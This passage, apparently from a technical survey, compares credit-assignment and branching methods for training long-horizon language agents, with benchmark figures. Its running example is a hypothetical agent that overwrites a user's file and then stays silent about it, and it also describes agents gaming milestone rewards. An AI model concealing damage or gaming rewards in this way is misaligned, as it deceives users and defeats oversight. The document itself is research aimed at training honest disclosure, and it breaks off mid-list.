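These are worst-case bounds for a particular kind of feedback, so an agent would not necessarily need 3.3 million times as many episodes. The learner in this model also differs from a language model trained by policy gradients, because it keeps a separate estimate for every combination of state and action. This is possible only when there are few combinations and they recur often.

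In the binary model, 299 good steps can outweigh a bad one. The model therefore better describes a judge asked whether the agent's conduct was good overall than one asked whether any violation occurred. If a reliable judge is looking for violations, a single concealment changes its answer from no to yes, however well the agent behaved otherwise. This is one reason not to ask about overall conduct.

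Checking whether an episode contains any violation can also become uninformative, but for the opposite reason. If an agent breaks a minor rule in 1% of its steps, about 95% of its 300-step episodes contain a violation, so nearly all of them get the same verdict. Only about 10% of its 10-step segments contain one, so shorter segments help with frequent lapses. This problem doesn't arise when an agent conceals something in one episode in twenty, and splitting its episodes into segments then helps mainly by narrowing down where the concealment happened.

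### Segments of unequal length

The segments most useful to a judge are usually unequal in length. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this theory to such segments. It also replaces the separate estimate for each state and action with a weighted sum of known features, so feedback about one step informs the estimates for similar steps. As in the earlier results, more segments help greatly with binary feedback but little with sum feedback.

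For unequal segments they considered binary feedback only. The algorithm chooses the cuts after each episode, and a segment of length $\ell$ adds

$$e^{\ell r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell r_{\max}}$$

to a sum whose square root appears in the regret bound. One long segment can dominate this sum. With $r_{\max} = 0.1$, ten segments of 30 steps give a square root of about 15. One segment of 120 steps and nine of 20 give about 400. For a fixed number of segments, equal lengths minimise the bound. Whether a better algorithm or analysis could benefit from unequal cuts remains open.

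Liu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. With four or six segments, equal cuts had the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the cuts became more uneven. But the episodes had only 24 steps and $r_{\max}$ was 0.1, so the exponential factor was 3.3 even for a single segment. The experiments don't test the range where the theory predicts enormous differences.

The theory also omits the main reason for cutting unevenly. It assumes that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, both of which the learner observes, so the placement of a boundary can't remove anything relevant from the feedback. But when a judge reads only one segment, its verdict on step 260 depends on whether that segment includes the listing at step 259. Equal cuts may therefore be best in the model but worse for judging honesty.

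### Milestones and two scales of comparison

Milestones can show progress in an episode that eventually fails. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, present a method called BEACON that cuts episodes at milestones and gives credit for reaching them. It detects milestones from changes in the environment, such as picking up an object in ALFWorld or moving to the right kind of page in WebShop, so it doesn't need a judge. If segment $k$ ends with a milestone at step $t_k$, each step $t$ in it receives

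$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}}\,\gamma^{\,t_k - t},$$

where $R_{\text{ms}}$ is the reward for a milestone and $\gamma = 0.95$. Steps closer to the milestone therefore get more. Steps after the last milestone get no such reward.

BEACON then adds two advantages:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = A^{\text{traj}}_i + \lambda A^{\text{seg}}_{i,t}.$$

The first is the usual GRPO advantage for the final result of episode $i$. The second compares the step's milestone reward with the average reward per step in the same segment, counting only episodes in the group that reached the same milestone. So an agent that finds the right object and later drops it can still get credit for finding it.

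With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, BEACON achieved a 91.4% success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. On the longest tasks, the rates were 92.9% for BEACON and 53.5% for GRPO. However, Yan and colleagues classify a task as long if its best solution takes more than seven steps, so these results provide little evidence about choices made hundreds of steps into an episode.

Cutting in the right places accounted for most of the improvement. When the researchers cut ALFWorld episodes at five random points instead of at milestones, the success rate was 74.2%, barely better than GRPO. With half of the milestones missing, it was 82.8%. Without the advantage for the whole episode, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, because the agent learned to reach milestones in ways that later made the task fail. On WebShop, where milestones correspond more closely to success, it was still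 67.9%. A developer who rewards conduct by segment should expect a similar problem if an agent can earn good verdicts on segments without behaving well over the whole episode.

Under BEACON, the agent would not learn to disclose. Neither option at step 260 completes a milestone, so the milestone reward for both depends only on how soon the agent reaches the next one. If disclosure takes a separate step, it delays the milestone by one step and lowers the reward for every earlier step in that segment by 5%. A report in the final message at step 300 comes after the last milestone and gets no segment credit.

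Adding disclosure as a milestone would create a worse problem, because an agent could earn the reward by overwriting a file and immediately admitting it. It would be safer to use the discovery of damage as a boundary that carries no reward, and then penalise concealment. BEACON's comparison would be useful because it would compare an agent that has found damage only with others that have too. But if agents find damage in one episode in ten, about 81% of groups of eight episodes will contain at most one such episode, so there will be nothing to compare.

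The method also assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, what happens next depends little on how it got there. This assumption is reasonable for household tasks but poor for honesty, because an agent that overwrote a file while getting its tests to pass should still tell the user.

### Giving each segment a role

A judge can also correct the credit that comes from the final result. In the method of Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, a judge assigns each segment one of four roles, and each role has a fixed value $c$:

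| Role | Meaning | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Directly advances the task, such as taking the target object | 1 |
| Useful exploration | Gathers new information | 0.5 |
| No progress | Harmless, but changes neither the task nor what the agent knows | −0.1 |
| Regression | Damages the work, or repeats something without learning anything new | −0.5 |

The method adds $\lambda c$ to the segment's GRPO advantage, with $\lambda$ set to 0.2 or 0.4 depending on the benchmark, and then standardises the results over the batch. This reduces the credit for bad steps in successful episodes and the blame for useful steps in failed ones. In one ALFWorld episode, an agent that needed to cool an apple examined the same fridge 15 times in a row and eventually succeeded. GRPO would reinforce all 34 steps of the episode equally, even though annotators classed 20 of them as regression.

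Each segment in these experiments was a single step, so they test the roles rather than any particular way of dividing an episode into segments. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, received up to five steps on either side but not the final result. The success rates below are for agents based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The two papers used different training set-ups, so each method is comparable only with its own GRPO baseline.

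| Benchmark | GRPO → BEACON | GRPO → TRIAGE |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.6% → 94.5% | 79.6% → 87.5% |
| WebShop | 66.1% → 79.7% | 70.1% → 77.2% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 49.1% → 64.3% | Not tested |
| Search-QA (questions that need searches) | Not tested | 43.3% → 48.1% |

The Search-QA figures come from a single training run. Before training, completed episodes averaged 43.9 steps on ALFWorld and 14.8 on WebShop. Training with TRIAGE shortened them to 21.9 and 6.8 steps, compared with 24.5 and 8.0 for GRPO.

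TRIAGE's roles worked better than a plain progress score. When the same judge instead scored each step's progress from −1 to 1, success was 84.8% on ALFWorld and 72.1% on WebShop, higher than with GRPO but lower than with TRIAGE. The penalty for regression mattered most, and without it success on ALFWorld fell to 81.4%.

Whether the method helped depended on the quality of the judge. Xu and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels for 135 segments, using the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. For regression in successful episodes, the judge scored 86.1 when it reasoned before answering and 29.2 when it didn't. An agent trained with the judge that didn't reason scored 76.8% on ALFWorld and 65.4% on WebShop, worse than an agent trained with GRPO alone. This result matters for honesty because an agent that conceals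 damage and then passes the tests also does something wrong in an episode that looks successful.

With its current roles, though, TRIAGE would probably favour the agent that stays silent. At step 260 that agent runs a test, which the judge would likely class as useful exploration, adding 0.1 to the advantage with $\lambda = 0.2$. A message to the user about an unrelated file neither advances the task nor gathers information, so it fits the definition of no progress and subtracts 0.02. These labels are guesses based on the definitions, since the experiments included no such choice.

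A developer could add a role for concealment with a value of −1, which would make silence score 0.2 lower than an honest step with a value of zero. But the five steps of context would still leave out the overwriting at step 40, though they include the listing. The step would also still carry the GRPO advantage for the test result, which is about +1 or −1 when half of the episodes pass. With that much noise, detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 200 exposures of each option. Using only the judge's verdict at that step would avoid this noise.

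### Steps, segments and whole episodes

The table below compares the three unit sizes for the 300-step example. It assumes that the judge reads the history up to the end of each unit, catches every concealment and wrongly flags 1% of innocent units, and that the agent conceals something in 5% of episodes.

| Unit | Judge calls | Tokens read | Tokens sharing each reward | False flags per episode | Flags that are right |
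|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 300 | 22 million | 500 | 3.0 | 1.6% |
| 30 steps | 10 | 825,000 | 15,000 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Whole episode | 1 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0.01 | 84% |

Judging segments instead of single steps greatly reduces the computation needed to give the judge the full history. Even with short episodes and a window of at most 11 steps, judging every step made each TRIAGE training update take about 1.9 times as long as a GRPO update. Xu and colleagues tested whether using the extra time for more GRPO training would work better. Doubling the number of GRPO updates raised success to 83.7% on ALFWorld and 73.4% on WebShop, still below TRIAGE.

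Segments also produce far fewer false flags than steps, but each false flag penalises more tokens. In all three rows, the judge wrongly penalises about 1,500 tokens per episode on average. The lower rate of false flags is therefore most useful when a person or a second judge checks the flags, since there are fewer to check and a larger share of them are correct.

The assumption of equal error rates favours larger units, because a judge has more opportunities to make a mistake in 30 steps than in one. If it made independent errors on 1% of steps, it would wrongly flag 26% of innocent segments, or about 2.6 per episode, and penalise some 39,000 innocent tokens. It might also overlook one silent step among 29 busy ones. Asking the judge a specific question, such as whether the agent has reported every file it changed outside the project, should reduce both kinds of error.

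Even a correct penalty on a 30-step segment falls mostly on tokens outside the choice being penalised. If the choice at step 260 takes up 200 tokens, it makes up 40% of its own step, 1.3% of the segment and 0.13% of the episode. Its share of the rewarded tokens is ten times larger with a segment reward than with an episode-end score, but 30 times smaller than with a step reward. The segment reward also penalises the listing at step 259 as much as the silence.

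For a single late choice, the segment is therefore more useful as context for the judge than as the unit that receives the reward. For drift, it is more useful as the unit of reward, because a shared penalty discourages all of the small edits that took the agent outside its task. The penalty also discourages any legitimate work between those edits, so the developer still needs examples of the same work done within the limits to show which part was wrong.

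## Comparing different choices from the same point

A developer who wants to train only the choice at step 260 can have the harness save the episode just before that step. The agent can then continue from there as often as needed, without rerunning the first 259 steps. This is called *branching*. The continuations share one history, so apart from chance, their scores differ only because of what the agent did next.

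### Eight continuations from step 259

In the running example, the agent lists the recently changed files at step 259 and sees the user's file among them. Branching would train the next choice as follows:

1. The harness saves the disk, any running processes and the transcript, including the listing.
2. It restores this state eight times, and the agent takes step 260 each time. Suppose it tells the user once and silently runs the next test seven times.
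3. A judge gives 1 for disclosure and 0 for silence.
4. Subtracting the average of 0.125 gives the disclosing step an advantage of 0.875 and each silent step −0.125.
5. Training applies these advantages to the tokens of step 260 only.

This is GRPO starting from a saved state instead of the beginning of a task. The group's average reward estimates what the agent can expect from that point, so each advantage measures the choice made there. The earlier steps, including the listing, get no credit or blame.

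A situation that arises in one episode in ten now arises in every continuation, so the agent has to run far fewer steps.

| How the agent reaches the choice | Steps for eight exposures |
|---|---|
| New episodes from the start | 24,000 |
| Saved state, continuing to step 300 | 328 |
| Saved state, step 260 only | 8 |

Finding the state still takes ten episodes on average, or 3,000 steps. Eight continuations from one state also repeat the same situation, so they add exposures but no variety. To get both, a developer could run 1,000 episodes, save the 100 states in which the agent has just found the damage, and continue each one eight times. The continuations would add 32,800 steps to the original 300,000, an 11% increase, and provide 800 exposures that would otherwise take 8,000 episodes.

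Continuations from the same point may all miss a rare choice. If the agent discloses one time in twenty, eight continuations include both choices only 34% of the time. Sampling only step 260 takes less compute than sampling full continuations, so groups can be larger, and 32 samples include both choices 81% of the time. The model has to read the 129,500-token history first, but it can do this once for all the samples.

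### What to score

The score has to come from the judge because disclosure can lower the test result. With the earlier pass rates of 70% after silence and 63% after disclosure, about 360 continuations of each kind would be enough to detect the difference at two standard errors. Training on the test results would then discourage disclosure.

For the judge to check for a later report, a continuation has to run to step 300, which takes 41 times as many steps as generating step 260 alone. Only the continuations that stay silent at step 260 need to run that far, since the others have already disclosed.

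Judging one step is easier in practice because the agent can write step 260 from the transcript, and the judge can assess it, without the developer restoring the machine to its state at step 259. The developer has to restore the machine only if the agent continues, for example because it checks the file's contents before deciding what to tell the user.

### Restarts in agent training

*PivotRL* (2026), which NVIDIA has used to train one of its Nemotron models, starts from transcripts of expert episodes. At each step of a transcript, it samples several actions from a frozen copy of the model, and a verifier marks each action as acceptable or not. The method keeps steps where the results are mixed and the average is low. During training, the current model samples new actions at those steps, and GRPO compares them. Scoring each action takes only a short run.

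*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restarts whole coding environments. Its harness saves the disk and the agent's context after every step. For each training task, the agent makes two attempts from the start, then restarts three times from a saved point in each. If at least one attempt succeeds, the restarts continue without help, and training applies credit only to the steps after the restart. If both fail, the same model reads the test feedback, chooses where to restart and writes the first new step.

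Both papers evaluated their trained models on complete tasks. PivotRL compared its model with one trained to imitate the same expert transcripts, and SPROUT compared its model with one trained on full episodes using GRPO.

| Method | Benchmark | Before training | Comparison | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PivotRL | τ²-Bench | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
| PivotRL | SWE-Bench Verified | 19.1% | 37.4% | 32.7% |
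| PivotRL | Terminal-Bench | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| PivotRL | BrowseComp | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| SPROUT | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| SPROUT | DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| SPROUT | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

These tasks are unusually long for research on credit assignment. Liu and colleagues' totals for DeepSWE work out to about 148 tool calls per attempt before training, whereas they say earlier reinforcement learning with restored environments involved 8 to 25 steps. Restarts also reduced the time per training update from 3.77 to 2.28 hours.

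It is less clear how much of SPROUT's gain comes from restarting. In a separate test of GPT-5.6 Luna without training, restarts with a written first step raised the share of DeepSWE tasks solved from 42.5% to 85.8%. Restarts without the written step raised it to only 49.6%. An agent returned to the same point with the same context apparently tends to repeat its mistake, and an agent that habitually stays silent would probably stay silent again. Writing the disclosure for it would help, but the result would no longer be a sample of the agent's own choices, so its score would not show how those choices compare.

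SPROUT's credit rule would also need to change before a developer used it for honesty. When both full attempts fail, training reinforces the entire first successful continuation, including the steps it inherited. That makes sense if the inherited steps are useful work, but in the running example it would reinforce overwriting the file at step 40 because the agent later admitted it.

An early version of PivotRL rewarded only actions that exactly matched the expert's, and it scored 57.3% on τ²-Bench, slightly worse than imitation. Two changes raised the score to 63.8%, one of which was to accept any equivalent action. Similarly, a judge that evaluates disclosure should accept any clear and honest message.

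### Where to branch

Branching at every step would take far too much compute. *RTPO* (2026) restarts from the boundary before each step, working backwards from the last step. This order suits late choices, but running seven continuations to the end from every step of a 300-step episode would take about 316,000 steps, the equivalent of about 1,050 full episodes.

On τ²-Bench and SWE-Bench, *PivotRL* found that 71% of randomly chosen steps gave no training signal because every sampled action succeeded or every one failed. Its filter removes such steps, but it could also remove the ones that matter most for honesty. If an agent discloses one time in twenty and the filter samples eight actions per state, none of the eight will disclose at 66% of the useful states, and the filter will discard those states. For rare choices, it would be better to keep every state in which the choice arises, whatever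 the agent currently does there.

*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, instead keeps states where the sampled actions differ. This can pick out useful states even if their rewards are all the same. But variation in actions is a poor guide to variation in honesty. An agent that always conceals the damage may do so while running eight different commands, and an agent that always runs the same command may be at an equally important point.

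Restarting at the first mistake would miss the later choice of whether to disclose it. In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026), the agent reviews a failed episode and retries from the earliest step it identifies as wrong. For the overwritten file, that is step 40. The agent would get useful practice in not overwriting files, but if it succeeded, it would have nothing to disclose at step 260. The developer needs a second restart point to train honesty, and the same simple code that opens a segment when a listing shows a damaged file could save that point.

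### What can't be restored

*Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during training, saves the state of running software along with the files and the model's context. SPROUT avoids having to save running software by forbidding background processes, so that everything lasting is on the disk. This restriction is reasonable for many coding tasks, but would rule out an agent that looks after a live server.

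The agent's context matters most when the choice is about honesty. *Returning to Development States* (2026) restores the machine to a promising point and hands it to an agent with a fresh context, which can help when the old approach has failed. In the running example, the new agent would find a changed file but have no record of having changed it, so it wouldn't know of any mistake of its own to conceal.

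Some effects lie outside any snapshot. Zhang lists web pages that change between visits, calls to outside services that fail or time out, and users whose replies are unpredictable. Restoring a snapshot also can't unsend an email. A simulated user solves part of this problem. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the dialogue together with the states of the agent and its tools, then branches by changing the user's reply. It uses these snapshots only to evaluate agents, but training could use them too. For decisions about disclosure, the simulated user would have to react believably, since a real user might thank the agent, get angry or stop the work.

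Restoring the transcript does not fully restore the model's state. When the model rereads the transcript, small numerical differences from the original run can affect what it does next. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much their results vary, and treating any difference between choices that is smaller than that variation as noise.

Saving snapshots is more manageable. *Planarian* (2026) compared its incremental snapshots with full ones during a search over software fixes. The full snapshots had ten times the overhead, but the search took only 9% longer with them because the system spent much of its time waiting for the language model.

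### Old states and full runs

Training from saved states changes the objective. Instead of maximising the expected score over the agent's own episodes, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)}\big[J(h,a)\big],$$

where $D$ is the collection of saved histories and $J$ is the judge's verdict. The current agent makes each choice, but an earlier version of it, or another model, produced the history. The agent can't improve its score by avoiding these histories, so it has no incentive to stop noticing its mistakes. It also keeps getting practice in disclosure after it has learned not to overwrite files.

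The drawback is that the histories become less like the ones the agent now produces. An older version may have reasoned in a different style or made cruder mistakes. A history may also include a plan to keep quiet, which makes silence more likely for a reason that no longer applies. Saved states also become less useful as the agent improves, because once it always discloses in them, all the scores are equal. A developer can replace them periodically, but collecting 100 new ones takes another 1,000 episodes.

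A developer could instead plant the mistake, for instance by editing a transcript so that the agent appears to have overwritten a file. Planted histories are quick to produce and easy to vary. But they may contain signs that something is wrong, such as a careless command in the middle of careful work, and the agent could learn to disclose the mistake only when it sees such signs.

The evidence on task success is fairly encouraging. PivotRL trained on short stretches of expert transcripts and improved performance on complete episodes in all four benchmarks, although it gained less than imitation on SWE-Bench Verified. It barely changed performance on mathematics, science and other tasks outside its training, whereas imitation lowered performance on those tasks by 9.5 points. Other developers hedge by training on both partial and complete episodes. SPROUT includes full attempts in every group,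 and *Apodex 1.1* (2026) mixes continuations from decisive points with complete tasks on which the agent gets no hints.

Completing a task gives an agent many chances to use what it learned, but disclosure depends on the agent recognising a single moment unprompted. A developer can check for carry-over by comparing the disclosure rate from saved states with the rate in ordinary full episodes. If the agent discloses in 90 of 100 natural exposures, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the check would reveal a large gap. The check takes 1,000 episodes but is needed only occasionally.

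### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods estimate credit for individual steps without restarting episodes. GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) compares steps from different episodes where the agent received the same observation. HCAPO (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*) uses the model itself to evaluate each action once the outcome is known. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a step made the right answer easier to predict. GACA (*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*) gives more weight to step-level credit where the model was uncertain, and *AttnSR* (2026) distributes credit according to the model's attention.

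The table gives success rates with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, except for TRACE, which used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Method | Compared with | ALFWorld | WebShop | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | GRPO | 77.6% → 90.8% | 66.1% → 75.2% | |
| HCAPO | GRPO | 77.6% → 91.4% | 66.1% → 73.8% | |
| GACA | GRPO | 77.6% → 98.2% | 66.1% → 83.6% | |
| AttnSR | PPO | 91.2% → 97.1% | 40.2% → 41.0% | |
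| TRACE | Untrained model | | | 8.4% → 42.6% |

The training set-ups differ, so the rows are not a ranking. ALFWorld and WebShop episodes are short, and GACA's experiments capped ALFWorld at 50 steps and WebShop at 15. Tao and colleagues designed TRACE for searches that take tens or hundreds of tool calls. All of these results are for task success, so the claims below about the choice at step 260 are inferences from how each method works.

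### Matching repeated states

GiGPO groups all the steps, across several episodes of the same task, at which the agent received an identical observation. If the agent stands in front of the same closed fridge in two household episodes, opens it in one and walks away in the other, the method can compare what happened afterwards. It adds this comparison to the usual advantage for the episode:

$$A_t = A^{\text{E}} + \omega\,\frac{g_t - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

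$A^{\text{E}}$ is the episode's advantage, $g_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward within the matched group, and $\omega$ is a fixed weight. This approximates branching when states recur often, as they do in a small simulated house.

The listing at step 259 contains file names and times that depend on the previous 258 steps, so another episode is very unlikely to produce the same text. GACA's implementation compares an unmatched step with all the other steps in the task's episodes. The late choice therefore loses the benefit of being compared only with other choices made in the same situation.

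A match can also be misleading, because "All tests passed" may appear both in an episode where the agent has overwritten a file and in one where it hasn't. Saying nothing is concealment only in the first, but GiGPO would treat both as the same choice. HGPO, a refinement that also compares recent history, scored 94.9% on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a four-step window, against 93.3% for GiGPO, but that window is too short to reach back to step 40.

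Matching steps more loosely gives more pairs to compare. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) matches two searches if they retrieve largely the same documents, and gives extra credit to steps that the agent cites as important and that recur only in successful episodes. On BrowseComp-Plus, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 8.5 percentage points higher than the best competing method. A developer could similarly match every step at which an agent discovers damage it has caused. With one such discovery in ten episodes, however, a group of eight episodes would seldom contain two.

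### Hindsight

HCAPO shows the model the successful final state and recalculates how probable each of its earlier actions now seems. It divides this figure by the average for the episode:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}, \qquad Q_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t} R.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)$ is the average probability of the action's tokens given the outcome, $T$ is the number of steps, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R$ is the final reward. The method limits $\rho_t$ to a fixed range, standardises $Q_t$ within the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage. An action gets more credit if it is more probable given the success.

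Knowing that the tests passed makes running a test seem natural, but it doesn't make it easier to predict that the agent told the user about an unrelated file. In a successful episode, HCAPO would therefore tend to give more credit to running a test silently than to disclosing the file. Tan and colleagues also remove all negative hindsight credit from successful episodes to avoid punishing useful steps by mistake, which would also prevent a penalty for concealment when the tests later pass. In failed episodes $R$ is zero, so $Q_t$ is zero at every step and honest and dishonest steps get the same hindsight credit.

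A developer could instead show the model an outcome in which the user knows about the damage. Disclosure, rather than silence, would then look natural. But this would still use the model as a judge, so it would need the same checks.

### Progress towards a known answer

TRACE requires a known correct answer, which it never shows to the agent. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model calculates the average log-probability $\bar{\ell}_k$ of that answer given the transcript so far. With $d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, the credit for the next step is

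$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Reducing the gap $d$ from 0.2 to 0.1 earns a credit of 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. The total credit depends only on the first and last values of $d$, so an agent can't earn more by adding pointless searches. The full method also spreads credit over a few neighbouring steps, because a search may help only when the agent opens one of the results. It then combines this credit with the GRPO advantage.

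For a coding task, the known answer might be a correct patch. Neither telling the user about an unrelated file nor leaving it out makes the patch easier to predict, so both choices earn about zero credit. If an agent leaves the file out and uses the step to run an informative test, it earns more credit than an honest agent that tells the user.

Using an honest report as the target would not work either. Suppose the frozen model had to predict the sentence "I overwrote your file." That sentence becomes much more probable at step 40, when the transcript first shows the agent overwriting the file, so TRACE would reward the damage. The probability might rise again at step 259, when the agent notices. By step 260 the transcript already contains the facts, so the probability would change little whether or not the agent told anyone. The method measures what the transcript reveals to a reader who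 can see all of it, which the user can't.

### Uncertainty

GACA combines the two advantages used by GiGPO, but varies the weight from step to step:

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^{\text{E}}_t + \lambda_t A^{\text{S}}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\{0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1\}.$$

$A^{\text{S}}_t$ is the comparison with matched steps, and $c_t$ measures how surprising the agent's output was. $c_t$ is the output's average negative log-probability per token divided by the average for the episode. A typical step has $c_t = 1$ and a step-level weight of 0.75. An output twice as surprising gets a weight of 1.

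This placement of weight mattered on ALFWorld. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA achieved 96.9%, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed weight and 88.5% when the researchers shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each episode. These comparisons are better evidence for the mechanism than the one with GRPO, because only the weights differed.

An agent that conceals damage 95% of the time does so with little uncertainty, so GACA would give that step less step-level credit than a difficult decision about code. Disclosing the damage might not raise the weight much either. Disclosure, with a probability of 5%, adds 3.0 to the total negative log-probability, or 0.015 per token in a 200-token output. If the episode's average is 0.3, $c_t$ rises by 0.05 and the weight goes from 0.75 to about 0.76. Differences in wording could easily hide a change that small.

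Methods that skip confident steps entirely would be worse for this purpose, because they would not correct an agent that had become confident in staying silent. Zhang describes one such method, CARL, which trains only on high-entropy actions and matched full training with 72% fewer updates.

### Attention

AttnSR uses the attention weights inside the model, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It starts from the final step, follows attention back through the episode and gives each intermediate step $k$ a share $p_k$ of a small extra reward:

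$$s_k = 0.25\,C\,(R - \bar{R})\,p_k.$$

$R$ is the episode's reward, $\bar{R}$ is a running average, and $C$ lies between 0 and 1, depending on how focused and consistent the attention is. Attention determines how the reward is distributed, in shares that add up to 1. Whether the reward is positive or negative depends on the outcome.

The agent completed 97.1% of 274 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91.2% for PPO alone. Giving later steps larger rewards regardless of attention achieved 92.3%, so the choice of steps seems to matter. The gains on WebShop and ScienceWorld were small, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The model's context was limited to 32,768 tokens, less than a quarter of the 150,000 in the running example.

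In the case of the overwritten file, AttnSR would reward or penalise the disclosure depending on the test results. If the agent disclosed the damage, repeated this in its final message and then failed the tests, attention would lead from the message back to the disclosure, and AttnSR would penalise it. The penalty would be small. When half of the episodes pass, the extra reward for all 299 intermediate steps totals at most 0.125 in either direction, so a step with a tenth of the attention would get at most 0.0125.

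Using an honesty verdict as the outcome would give the credit the right sign but still assign it to the wrong steps. A final message that leaves out the file would probably draw little on the listing at step 259 or the silence after it. The penalty would fall mainly on the steps the message describes, most of which are probably honest work.

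## Locating the wrong step and correcting it in place

Most of the methods so far turn a judgment of the agent's conduct into a number, but a developer can also give the correction in words. A person, a program or a model first finds the step where the agent went wrong. The developer then writes a sentence about what the agent should have done there and trains the model to act as though it had read that sentence. For the agent that stays silent at step 260, the sentence could be a reminder to tell users about damage to their files.

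### Finding the decisive step in a log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test whether models can find the step that made a task fail. It has 184 logs of failed tasks from systems in which several agents take turns. Three experts marked the *decisive error* in each log, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

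In the best of three simple methods, GPT-4o read a log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. It identified the right step 14.2% of the time, averaged over the benchmark's shorter and longer logs, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports how often models named the right step on the same benchmark. The Qwen rows in the table are for a small open model.

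| Model | Short logs (about 9 steps) | Longer logs (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of three prompts | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probe | 47.6% | 28.6% |

Every percentage is a multiple of 1/63 for the short logs and 1/28 for the longer ones, which suggests that the test sets contain only 63 and 28 logs. If so, Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 of the longer logs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows that strong models find the step in about half of the short logs and a third of the longer ones, but it doesn't show which model is better.

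The last row comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its answer. Zheng and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each step and trained the probe to tell the failing step from the others. In all seven small models they tested, the probe located the step more often than the model's own answers did. They conclude that the models encode information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers.

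That conclusion needs some caution, because the probe learned from labelled logs and the prompted models did not. Part of its advantage may come from learning which kinds of steps the annotators tend to mark. The small models' probes also did no better than the best answers from large models. Still, a developer with labelled examples of concealment could train a similar probe and run it with very little compute.

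### Causes and breaches

The agent's silence about an unrelated file at step 260 could never be a decisive error in Who&When. If the tests pass, there is no failure to explain, and if they fail, telling the user about the file would not have made them pass.

Finding a decisive error requires a model to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and then check that no earlier mistake also qualifies. Recognising a breach of a stated principle may well be easier, because the model only has to compare a step with the principle and with what the agent already knew. The step-level safety detectors described earlier caught about nine in ten unsafe tool calls or more, although with many false alarms. Unlike a dangerous tool call, however, the concealment at step 260 isn't visible in the step itself.

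A related experiment suggests that visible errors are easier to locate. In *HINT-SD*, Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model review its own failed episodes and choose up to three steps to correct, then compared its choices with those of GPT-5.4-mini. The two models agreed on the exact step 85% of the time for errors that produced an explicit failure, such as a rejected tool call. For errors in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation, they agreed 57% of the time, or 85% if a difference of one step counts as agreement. Concealment is more like the second kind, since no error message follows it. The experiment compared only two models and used no human labels.

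Neither Who&When nor this comparison measures how often a judge finds a known concealment in a log of several hundred steps, which is the accuracy that matters here. A developer could measure it by planting concealments in long logs. For damaged files, the simple code that opens a segment when the agent discovers damage could also do most of the search.

### A hint at the faulty step

In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described how the company, which makes AI coding tools, corrects single steps in long training episodes. In one example, an agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on with hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. At that turn, Cursor inserts a short hint that lists the available tools. With the hint, the model gives a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid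 tool. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only.

For the overwritten file, the procedure would be:

1. Code or a judge picks out step 260, where the agent ran a test and said nothing.
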